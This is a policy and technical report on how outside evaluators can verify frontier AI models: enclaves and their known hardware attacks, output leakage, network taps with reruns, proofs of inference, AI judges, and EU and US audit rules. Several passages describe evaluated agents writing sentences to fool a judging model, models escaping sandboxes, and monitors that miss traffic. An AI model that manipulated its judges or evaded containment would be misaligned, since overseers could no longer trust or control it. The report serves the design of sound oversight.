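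Later fixes have helped only partly. The integrity feature in newer Intel processors makes attacks like Battering RAM harder, but Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the weakness behind TEE.fail in current processors with a software update. AMD has sometimes released fixes for attacks it considers out of scope. In December 2025 it released firmware updates for one such attack, which also required physical access, according to its bulletin *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

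Physical custody of the machine doesn't prevent every attack either. *Fabricked* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's enclaves that requires no physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that it gives a malicious host full access to protected memory, can forge attestations, and succeeded every time. According to the paper, AMD and Intel officially place the motherboard maker's firmware outside the trusted computing base. In practice, the host could break the enclave's guarantee by exploiting how memory is set up at start-up. A neutral operator therefore has to control the machine's software as well as physical access to it, and the evaluator should check for new security bulletins before every run.

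The ICML proposal's claim that the hardware is production-ready is thus reasonable for a neutral site with careful operators, but too generous for a machine that the developer holds without seals.

### When the results themselves leak

Even a perfect enclave has to release some output, and a dishonest program can hide secrets in it. Suppose the evaluator's code may report one score. A score with ten decimal places can take about 10¹⁰ values, enough to carry about 33 bits of the model's weights. Rounding it to a whole percentage leaves only 101 possible values, which can carry fewer than 7 bits.

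A limit on total output works the same way. If no more than 10 megabytes may leave during an evaluation, no program can carry out more than 10 megabytes of the model through that channel. GLM-5.1 takes up 744 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so a thief would get at most about one part in 74,000 of the model.

But the same limit does almost nothing to protect small secrets. At 200 bytes each, 500 test questions take up 100 kilobytes and would fit into the allowance 100 times over. The developer should therefore receive nothing from the enclave except the agreed result, and preferably only after the evaluator has seen it. A description of the model's architecture might fit on a page, so someone also has to review what the evaluator takes out.

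Repeated queries can also reveal more together than each does alone. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and 69 when the evaluator leaves out the last question, the evaluator learns that the model got the last question right. One such fact is harmless, but thousands of precise measurements of a model's internals could help someone copy it. The limit should therefore apply to the whole evaluation rather than reset with each run.

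Information can also escape without passing through the output. For example, a host can watch the timing of an enclave's activity. AMD's *SNPeek* treats such side channels as known and out of scope, although newer processors have some protections. OpenMined's team warned that the problem could grow when many GPUs work together, because the timing of their messages may reveal something about the model.

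Charnock and colleagues warn that overly restrictive terms can prevent evaluators from pursuing unexpected findings. An investigator who sees a strange answer wants to read the full transcript, try another prompt and look at a different layer. In an enclave, each of these steps may need new code and the developer's approval. Agreeing on one computation took people about 27 minutes in the 2024 trial. At that pace, approving 20 computations would take about nine hours.

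A standard interface like the one in the ICML proposal could remove much of this delay. The two sides would approve a set of tools once, and the evaluator could combine them freely within the output limit. The developer also would not see each new idea the evaluator had. But the evaluator could still ask only questions that the tools' designers had foreseen.

*Auditor in a box* describes another way to recover some flexibility. A model with public weights runs inside the enclave and carries out agreed commands on private data. It could read 10,000 confidential transcripts and report how many show an agent hiding its actions. A working demonstration exists. As with any AI analysis of evidence, the evaluator would still have to measure how often the model makes mistakes.

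For open-ended investigations, it may be better to let evaluators see more than they can take away. An evaluator could view transcripts and activations on a screen in a secure room at the developer, and the output limit would apply only to files. The developer might be watching, so this arrangement suits a search for unexpected behaviour better than it suits a test with secret questions. The enclave is most useful for such tests, where both sides know in advance what will run and what should come out.

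## What can be done if neither side trusts the other's chips?

An enclave is of little use to an evaluator who distrusts the maker of its chips, or to rival governments that distrust each other's manufacturers. Researchers have proposed two ways to check a computation without a chip that both sides trust. The verifying side can have part of it rerun on several unrelated machines or demand a mathematical proof of the result. For questions that no calculation can settle, another proposal is to have an AI model read the private material and give only a short answer.

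### Recording everything and checking a little

The most detailed plan for reruns comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya, describes a system for an agreement between hostile states, but the same steps would work for an evaluation, with the evaluator as the verifier. The paper is a working draft in which Cankaya asks experts to find mistakes, and nobody has built the whole system.

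1. The verifier installs network taps, devices that copy the traffic on the cables into and out of a group of AI servers. A tap has fixed circuits that nobody can reprogram. It computes a fingerprint of each batch of traffic without interpreting the contents.
2. The fingerprints leave over an optical fibre that splits in two, so that both sides receive the same ones. The developer keeps the traffic itself, and recomputes the fingerprints to make sure that the tap has sent nothing else. It can also write a manifest, a list of what each range of fingerprints covers.
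3. At any later time, the verifier picks some fingerprints at random and sends its choice in over a one-way link.
4. The developer brings the matching traffic into an isolated environment in its own building. At least three small computer clusters work there, one that the developer trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each checks the fingerprints, reassembles the request and runs the model on it again.
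5. A result leaves the environment only if the clusters agree on it, and both sides see it.

The developer has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will choose, so it cannot prepare a few clean ones for inspection. Choosing at random also limits how many records the verifier needs to check. If 3,000 checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false, whether there are a million records or a billion. The developer also keeps the old traffic, so the verifier can recheck it later with better analysis software, which a developer that cheated would have had to anticipate.

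### What each side relies on

The verifier relies on its own taps and its own cluster. The developer is more exposed, because the verifier's cluster handles the developer's weights and its customers' data. The developer relies on comparing everything the verifier's cluster sends out with its own cluster's output, and on simple optical parts that control where data can flow. A fibre splitter, for example, can be two strands of glass fused together, which either side can examine under a microscope.

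Cankaya argues that this is far easier than building a chip that both rivals trust. Researchers have hidden a backdoor in a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding circuits, and even an electron microscope would hardly reveal it.

The clusters still need fast AI chips, which the verifier may have to buy from a company it distrusts. Cankaya proposes putting a small, simple device in charge of each fast machine. The device gives the machine the question but withholds the answer that the developer claims the model gave, then compares the machine's answer with the claimed one. Because a compromised machine doesn't know the expected answer, it can only produce a match by doing the calculation.

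Using several kinds of hardware helps only if they fail independently. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of secretly controlling any one of three clusters, and needs all three to produce a false all-clear. If the chances are independent, the attacker succeeds one time in a million (0.01³). But if all three clusters use the same software library, and there is a 0.1% chance that it contains a flaw the attacker can exploit, the overall risk is at least one in 1,000. Adding a fourth cluster with the same library would not lower that minimum. Independence is hard to achieve because few companies make fast AI chips and much of the software that runs on them is shared.

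Requiring the clusters' outputs to match also protects only the official output. A single compromised cluster could still leak secrets by radio or through the power line, so the design includes shielding, guards and sensors. The verifier's cluster could also send a message by failing on purpose, since each failed comparison conveys one bit. The two sides therefore have to agree in advance on how many failures to tolerate.

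Finally, the taps cover only the servers behind them. If the developer answers some requests from a building without taps, the verifier has no fingerprint to challenge for those requests.

### One record, from commitment to result

Suppose an evaluator sends 500 questions to a model in March, and the developer says that checkpoint R12 answered all of them. The developer has already given the evaluator a fingerprint of R12's weights. During the test, a tap records 9C4E as the fingerprint of the traffic containing question 212 and its answer.

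In April the evaluator draws 50 of the 500 questions at random, including question 212. The developer brings the traffic into the isolated environment, together with the weights, the system prompt and a record of the settings. Each cluster checks that the traffic has the fingerprint 9C4E and that the weights are those of R12, then runs the model on the question and gets the same answer the evaluator received in March. The environment releases one line, "212: match". The evaluator now knows which model answered and that the declared settings were the real ones, but has seen neither the weights nor the system prompt.

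The check can also fail in three ways, which call for different responses.

| What happens | What it means |
|---|---|
| The developer cannot produce traffic with the fingerprint 9C4E | The developer has failed the challenge |
| The traffic is genuine, but R12 gives another answer | The declared settings were wrong, something malfunctioned, or another model answered |
| The clusters disagree with one another | Nothing leaves the environment, and both sides investigate the clusters |

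If a cheaper model had answered 10% of the questions, a sample of 50 would include at least one of those answers more than 99% of the time. An evaluator who looked only at scores would need thousands of questions to notice the same substitution. But this advantage depends on being able to distinguish the two models reliably by rerunning the sampled questions, which is harder than it sounds.

### Why honest reruns differ

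Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order of the steps can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might have to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each addition gives 100.4, which it rounds back to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. AI chips add up thousands of numbers for every value in the network, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the server is handling at once. The differences are tiny, but when two words are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and then the rest of the answer changes too.

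The verifier can try to reproduce the rounding exactly. According to Cankaya, the developer needs to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the work among chips, the software versions, and the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment. With this record, another kind of machine can imitate the original order of additions. Cankaya has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small public model, with software not yet optimised for speed.

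The alternative is to accept small differences, as *DiFR* (2025) does. The verifier's copy of the model reads the claimed answer in a single pass, instead of writing its own, and the verifier measures how far each word departs from what the model would have chosen. If a small numerical difference changes one word, the verifier can still compare the words that follow. Cankaya writes that the method can detect quantisation and any other change that disturbs the numbers at least as much. Smaller changes could go undetected.

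Any such tolerance produces some false alarms. If one honest answer in 1,000 fails the test, an audit of 1,000 honest answers has a 63% chance of at least one failure. A single failure is then weak evidence of cheating, so the two sides should agree beforehand how many failures would justify an investigation.

A developer could also avoid the problem by running a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which every machine adds up identically. This version would differ slightly from the original model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) compared whole-number versions with the originals. For Qwen2.5-32B, a public model with 32 billion parameters, the two versions had the same most likely next word at 86.3% of positions. For two newer Qwen3 models, scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics stayed within two percentage points of the original. An evaluator could accept that difference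 in most capability tests, provided they report which version they tested.

### Proofs instead of reruns

With a whole-number model, the developer can also prove mathematically that an answer came from particular weights. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights and attaches to each answer a proof that a model with those weights gives that answer to the question. The evaluator checks the proof on an ordinary computer, without the weights and without trusting any of the developer's machines. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the evaluator learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answer reveals.

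Such proofs work because checking a calculation can take much less effort than doing it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. A checker can pick a random list of numbers r and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results will almost certainly differ. For tables with n rows and columns, this check takes about n² steps, while redoing the multiplication takes about n³. Proofs of inference apply related tricks to committed numbers that the checker never sees in full.

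Proofs of inference have become much faster to produce. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which the company built with university researchers and the cryptography firm StarkWare. FlashProve would need about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove the same number from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The table combines figures from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) with those Solberg gives for Sable, a system released in November 2026.

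| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active for each token | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
| Extra computing | About 72 to 94 times ordinary use | 41 to 50 times ordinary use |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
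| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Covers randomly sampled answers | No | Yes |

At FlashProve's speed, one GPU would need about 80 minutes to generate proofs for a test of 500 questions with 1,024 tokens each, and the evaluator would need less than two and a half hours to check them. Computing time is therefore no longer a good reason to refuse proofs for a short question-and-answer test. This conclusion doesn't extend to agents, whose transcripts can run far beyond 16,384 tokens.

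Proving speed also depends heavily on the equipment and settings. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reran an older system, zkLLM, and found that a proof took about 25.5 minutes, 1.9 times as long as zkLLM's creators had reported for a model with 13 billion parameters.

A developer can reduce the computation needed by proving only a random sample of its answers. Cankaya calculates that even with zkLLM, 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 answers a day from a model of that size. If every proof succeeded, a verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's answers came from the wrong model.

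*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes saving effort by checking only part of the computation behind each answer. The developer commits to all the intermediate values, and the verifier asks to see a few of them, along with the weights that connect them. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof of a model with 7 billion parameters. But each check reveals some weights to the verifier, and a single check can miss a change elsewhere in the network.

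### What a proof does not show

A proof ties an answer to a commitment, but the evaluator has to find out by other means which model the commitment represents. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, points out that customers must get the commitment from a trusted party that vouches for the model's identity. Otherwise a proof, like an attestation, can be valid even if the answer came from a weakened model.

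Proofs, like an enclave's signed confirmations, are more useful when customers receive them too, because matching commitments show that evaluators and customers got answers from the same weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants at a workshop on AI verification considered this one of the most practical uses. Matching commitments still wouldn't show which model produced answers sent without proofs, or whether the company uses a stronger model internally.

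Today's services could not simply add proofs to the answers they already give. Ticong reports that none of 192 answers generated in the ordinary way matched the first choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. The developer would have to run the whole-number model both during the evaluation and for customers.

Evaluators also need to check which part of an answer a proof covers. In FlashProve's main benchmark, each proof covered one generated token per request, although checking every token took no longer. Solberg notes that FlashProve also accepts a truncated answer as if it were a complete, shorter one. In a test of dangerous knowledge, the missing part could contain the dangerous information. Sable proves that the answer ended where the model stopped generating.

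Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model. At one proof per question, 40 tests of 500 questions would reach that number, so Sable suits models with public weights. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, and according to Infobae, the time it takes to generate a proof could leak information about the weights.

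Some trust in software remains as well. FlashProve includes a security proof for its protocol, written with the proof checker Lean, and a slow verifier that is also proved correct. According to Help Net Security, the fast verifier has agreed with the slow one in every test but has not been proved correct, and someone still has to read the formal statements to confirm that they describe the right thing.

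A proof doesn't keep the evaluator's questions secret, because the developer has to run the model on them to produce it. Reruns have the same limitation. Both methods protect the integrity of the evidence and the developer's secrets, but an evaluator with a confidential test still needs an enclave or some other protected machine.

### An AI model as the go-between

Reruns and proofs can establish which model wrote a text, but not whether the text shows an agent deceiving its user. Ordinary code can search transcripts for particular words or commands, but an agent can hide its actions in ways no programmer has listed. An auditor in a box can make such judgements. It is a model with public weights, so both sides can study it beforehand, and it reads private material inside an enclave and releases only an agreed answer. Cankaya proposes running similar "inspector agents" in the isolated clusters,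 and mentions one system that can reply only "True", "False", "Unsure" or "Error".

An answer that short leaks almost nothing, but it also hides the evidence needed to judge it. Suppose the model reads 10,000 transcripts, of which 20 show an agent hiding its actions. If it correctly flags 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will report 118 cases, of which about 100 are mistakes. An evaluator who sees only the total could accuse the developer of a problem about six times as large as the real one. The agreement should therefore let people read some of the flagged transcripts, perhaps on a screen inside the developer's building. The developer also needs a way to appeal by supplying context that the model lacked. Each appeal should go into a log that both sides can read, because a developer with unlimited attempts could keep rewording its explanation until the model accepted one.

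Manipulation is a greater danger than honest error. A transcript can contain a sentence written to influence the judging model, such as a claim that a supervisor had approved everything. Because the judging model's weights are public, a dishonest developer can test sentences on its own copy until one works. The agents under investigation may also write such sentences. Choosing the judge at random from several models makes the attack harder, since the same text has to fool all of them. This protection is only partial, because models trained on similar data can share a weakness.

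The two sides also have to agree on the question. "Did the agent hide its actions?" could include an agent that deleted a temporary file, or exclude one that told the truth in a misleading way. The evaluator will want a broad question and the developer a narrow one. They can test different wordings on invented transcripts and compare the cases where the answers change, so that they are at least arguing about concrete examples. The judging model can assess only the records the developer gives it, so an evaluator with access to the developer's systems has to return from time to time to check that it still receives all the relevant ones.

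### How the methods compare

| Method | Readiness | Main cost | What the evaluator can learn | What the evaluator still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taps and reruns on diverse hardware | A design, with many of its parts on sale | Taps, guards and a few racks of computers | Anything the recorded traffic shows, even years later | Its own tap and cluster, physical security, and that no traffic bypasses the taps |
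| Comparison that tolerates small differences | Working software | One extra pass over each sampled answer | Whether the claimed model plausibly wrote the answer | The machine that runs the comparison, and the threshold |
| Proof of inference | Research prototypes | About 40 to 95 times the ordinary computing | Which committed weights wrote the answer | The mathematics, the checking program, and the source of the commitment |
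| AI model as go-between | Working demonstration | People's time to agree on the question | A judgement about the meaning of private material | The protected machine, the judging model, and the completeness of the records |

The full design with taps is more than most evaluations of a company need, and some of its parts don't exist yet, including a fixed circuit that strips hidden messages from network traffic at the speed required. But an evaluator could use the design's basic procedure now. The developer's servers would send the evaluator a fingerprint of every request and answer as the test runs, and the evaluator would later choose 50 of the requests to rerun on a machine that both sides have inspected. Without taps, a developer could send fingerprints of false records from the start, but those records would have to pass a rerun of the declared model, and the developer wouldn't know in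 advance which ones the evaluator will choose.

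## What do laws, standards and contracts require of the environment?

A developer will install network taps, provide reproducible builds or let an evaluator bring its own computer only if it wants to or if somebody can force it to. Laws now give some outsiders a right to deep access and set rules on their independence. But they barely regulate the equipment, so the evaluator and the developer mostly have to agree on it by contract.

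### European Union: a strong power and a voluntary code

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving AI evaluators the powers of a bank inspector. Under *Article 92*, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, may evaluate a model to judge compliance when the provider's written answers are not enough, or to investigate large-scale risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and providers that refuse access face fines.

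Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can request source code, weights, the machines that host the model, and the means to inspect and change the system while it runs, up to everything the provider's own employees can access. It can also set a minimum speed, so that a provider can't nominally comply by offering a connection too slow for testing. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

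The Commission may order the provider to turn off logging that could track the Commission's access, where the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. A sensible order would stop the logging of prompt text but keep the record of who connected and when, which helps detect anyone using a stolen login.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research have such contracts, so some of the most experienced evaluators may have trouble qualifying. The Commission must also check that experts have information security protocols. But the regulation doesn't specify whose laptops experts should use, or how they should contain a model that might attack other systems.

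Companies that hire their own external evaluators can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice instead. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories use it to show that they meet binding duties on the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Appendix 3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate such a model, unless it is similar to or safer than one already judged safe, or the company searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Evaluators should get "adequate access", which can include the model's activations and the version with the fewest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't specify the appropriate depth of access. Appropriate access could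 mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, which they match to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively.

The Code also forbids signatories to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an external evaluator's test runs without the evaluator's express permission. This rule applies whether a developer trains on the questions or only reads them to prepare a reply, but it doesn't cover the evaluator's notes. Appendix 4 is much more detailed about protecting the model weights, and calls for encrypted storage, a register of every device that holds a copy, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, and trusted execution environments "as appropriate". A signatory could take all of these measures and still be able to read the notes on a laptop it gives the evaluator.

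The Code requires evaluators to be independent but does not define independence. In June 2026 the AI Office was still asking experts what to require, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

### The research exemption

The containment failures of 2026 may become the first big test of the AI Act's powers. By mid-October the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

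Some lawyers argue that the law does not cover such tests. They are probably relying on the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On this reading, an unreleased model in a sandbox is not yet regulated, even if it acts outside the sandbox.

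The argument is weaker for a model that was already on sale when it was tested. Accepting it would also leave a large gap, because evaluators do some of their most dangerous testing before release. The Code expects signatories to manage risks during development too, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's scope.

### United States: one audit law and a framework nobody can read

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

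The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* adds that neither side may have a financial interest in the other and that payment may not depend on the audit's result.

The auditor must follow the developer's security protocols and confidentiality requirements, according to DLA Piper (2026), so the developer has more control over which equipment is used. A developer could use such a protocol to require the auditor to work on the developer's laptops. In a Commission evaluation, the Commission has more control because it sets the technical conditions.

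The audit also covers only whether the developer complied with the law's requirements for its safety framework. The developer writes that framework, so if it says little about isolating test environments, the auditor may have little to check. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit report. The developer must keep each report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

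California's SB 53 was a model for much of the Illinois law but doesn't require audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Under SB 53, developers must describe how they use outside evaluators but don't have to hire any. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common template among the states, so other states may copy the audit requirement. In Congress, a bipartisan discussion draft called the "Great American AI Act" also raises the idea of independent audits.

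Federal testing before release is officially voluntary. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

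The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whose machines the government's testers use, what they may keep or how they contain a model. The October guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA on isolating tests is public but voluntary.

### What the industry and evaluators have written

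A report on third-party assessments by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, describes what members do or are considering, and acknowledges that no prescribed standards exist yet. It says assessors should get "only the minimum information necessary" and, before receiving it, should show that they can protect it. The report has no matching principle for protecting the evaluator's secrets, such as its test questions.

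The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published the AEF-1 standard in 2025. It sets "minimum operating conditions", including enough technical access to assess the property in question. According to Brundage and colleagues, it also bans fees that depend on results, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and lets them choose their own methods. In 2026 the forum endorsed embedded assessments. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, its conditions require evaluators to keep full editorial control and avoid significant commercial ties to the companies they assess. These rules protect an evaluator's judgement, but they do not stop the developer from monitoring the laptop the evaluator works on.

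Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for access when they wrote their RUSI report. They want developers, evaluators and governments to agree on one set of access tiers, perhaps AL1 to AL3, and to match each kind of evaluation to the access it needs. Alongside their risk matrix, they list security measures that are unusually specific about equipment, including enclaves, hardware keys and logins that expire automatically. But they make developers alone responsible for every technical measure, which suits protecting weights better than protecting an evaluator's tests.

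| Instrument | Status | Equipment | Network security | Evaluator independence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act and 2026 regulation | Binding | The provider's machines, not the evaluator's | Experts need security protocols | Yes | Yes, in detail |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Mainly to protect weights | Yes, mostly the developer's | Required but undefined | Yes, depth left open |
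| Illinois SB 315 | Binding, audits from 2028 | Left to the developer's protocols | Left to the developer's protocols | Financial interests and fees | All necessary materials |
| California SB 53 | Binding | No | Developer describes its own | No | No |
| Federal testing framework | Voluntary on paper | Not public | Not public | Not public | Up to 30 days before release |
| Frontier Model Forum report | Description of practice | No | Assessors' handling of data | In general terms | Minimum necessary |
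| AI Evaluator Forum conditions | Voluntary | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | Enough for the test |
| RUSI report | Proposal | Yes | Yes | No | Shared tiers |

### Four levels of assurance

A company can meet any of these rules and still leave readers unsure how far to trust the finished audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026, which describe how much the auditor still takes on trust. They are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator can reach. Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost estimates are very rough.

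| Level | Typical audit | What the auditor still assumes | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, API access to one system | The company's statements are broadly true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months, grey-box access, internal documents, interviews | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years, white-box access, authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
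| AAL-4 | Continuous checks by several teams, including of hardware | Nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or break established cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's team at Anthropic has deeper access than AAL-1 requires, but it works on Anthropic's hardware, so many of its findings still depend on Anthropic not deceiving it.

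At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. Logs must be kept so that tampering can be detected, and the software that secures them must be open source and mathematically proved correct. Auditors check attestations from the hardware and destroy sample devices to look for alterations. Several independently chosen teams use separate tools and staff, so that one corrupt auditor cannot hide a problem. They inspect buildings without notice and offer employees rewards for reporting theft or undeclared computing. Other specialists test the verification system by attacking it.

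These teams also have to look for models the company never mentioned. One way is to account for how its computing power is used. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 AI chips, which provide 2.4 million chip-hours a day, and its declared work uses 2.2 million. The auditors must find out whether the other 200,000 chip-hours, about 8%, were idle, under repair or training a hidden model.

Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-4 infeasible when they wrote, but thought it might be ready in late 2027 if major investment began soon. That timeline looks optimistic because anyone with physical possession of a server can forge some hardware attestations with less than $1,000 of equipment, so AAL-4 would also need seals or neutral custody. Their estimate of "several million dollars" seems low for multiple full teams and a supply of AI hardware to destroy.

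### The clauses of an access agreement

Because the law leaves so much open, the contract has to say who supplies each computer and, most importantly, who holds administrator rights. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments in which the company can neither observe nor influence the tests, but they also suggest giving auditors "monitored and secured corporate devices". Both are possible if the evaluator also has its own computer for tests and notes.

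The next clause should state who may read the evaluator's data and for what purpose. The EU Code covers only the inputs and outputs of test runs, so the clause needs a separate sentence on notes, messages and search histories.

A log retention policy needs to set a minimum period for security records and a maximum for the evaluator's text. Six months is too short for security records. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed an incident from January, and if the logs had been deleted after six months, the evidence would have been gone by then.

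The contract should require the developer and the evaluator to notify each other of incidents by a deadline set in hours. Hurel and colleagues propose that evaluators report breaches, and that they tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours. The evaluator needs the same promise from the developer, for instance if someone steals the developer's logs of the evaluator's questions. Anthropic already requires some testing partners to follow its containment practices. The contract should also state who warns an outside organisation if a model attacks it.

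Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest giving the developer a fixed period to correct factual errors and redact narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The evaluator should be free to state whether a redaction affects its conclusions. METR and Redwood did this in their report on the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information. Charnock, Williams and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let the developer block publication of the findings, as long as the public still learned the purpose and dates of the review. This might attract hesitant companies, but they would be most tempted to use the clause when the findings were bad.

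A revocation clause should let the developer suspend access immediately in an emergency. It should also require written reasons, provide for an appeal and specify what happens to the evaluator's notes.

Evaluators need a safe harbour, a promise that the developer won't sue them for good-faith work within the agreed scope. The clause should also preserve their whistleblowing rights. A safe harbour binds only the developer and the evaluator, so if a model under test breaks into another company's systems, that company can still sue. The contract should therefore also settle who pays the damages, because an evaluation group with a dozen staff could not survive unlimited liability.

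Suppose a contract covers all of this except log retention and revocation. On day 12 of a 20-day assessment, the evaluator discovers that a monitor ignores one type of traffic. On day 13 the developer closes the account and takes back the laptop with the evaluator's notes. It says the evaluator opened files outside the agreed scope but gives no details, because the contract doesn't require any. The evaluator asks for the access logs, which would show what it had opened. But the developer deletes logs after 30 days, and they are gone by the time the lawyers first meet in week seven. Nobody can now establish whether the evaluator broke a rule. The evaluator has only its memory of the flaw, which the non-disclosure agreement covers.

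A revocation clause would still have let the developer suspend access on day 13, but would have required it to give reasons within a day, seal the notes and bring the dispute to an independent mediator within a week. A retention clause would have preserved the logs, without which the mediator would have had only two conflicting accounts.

### Should the law fix the details?

One argument for making detailed terms mandatory is that evaluators have little bargaining power. An evaluator needs access to do its work, while the developer can choose another evaluator or, where no rule applies, none at all. An evaluator that insists on using its own computer may therefore lose the job. If every contract has to include the same terms, developers can't look for the most pliable evaluator, and both sides spend less time negotiating. Readers can also compare audits more easily when they know that none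 of the developers could read the evaluators' notes.

Developers have resisted even the basic requirement of mandatory third-party assessment. The European think tank interface described it as arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting of the EU Code, and defended it against mounting industry opposition by citing the scandals at Enron, Wirecard and Boeing.

Critics reasonably object that detailed rules are too rigid. A law written in early 2025 might have required evaluators to rely on attested enclaves, and researchers broke several of those that autumn. The Frontier Model Forum also stresses that its members have different aims for outside assessments and that the methods are still developing.

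Detailed rules also cost small evaluators a larger share of their income. If a required security certification costs $100,000 a year, a group that does one $400,000 audit a year would spend a quarter of its income on it, while a large firm that does 30 such audits would spend less than 1%. The EU Code offers the AI Office's help to small developers that need to arrange external evaluations, but not to small evaluators.

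Strict qualifications could reduce outside scrutiny. Under the Code, a developer that searches early and finds no adequately qualified evaluator may go ahead without one, although it must take the added uncertainty into account. Every new requirement shrinks the pool of qualified evaluators and makes that exception easier to use.

The law should therefore require every agreement to cover the same points, including who administers the devices, who can read the evaluator's data and how long the logs are kept, and require those terms to be public. It should also make a few terms compulsory, such as the ban on reading test questions without permission and the evaluator's right to disclose that a redaction matters. Regulators can leave the choice of products and security techniques to standards that are easier to update. They can also scale the security requirements to the level of access, since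 an evaluator who sends prompts to a model already on sale doesn't need the same defences as one who can reach the weights.
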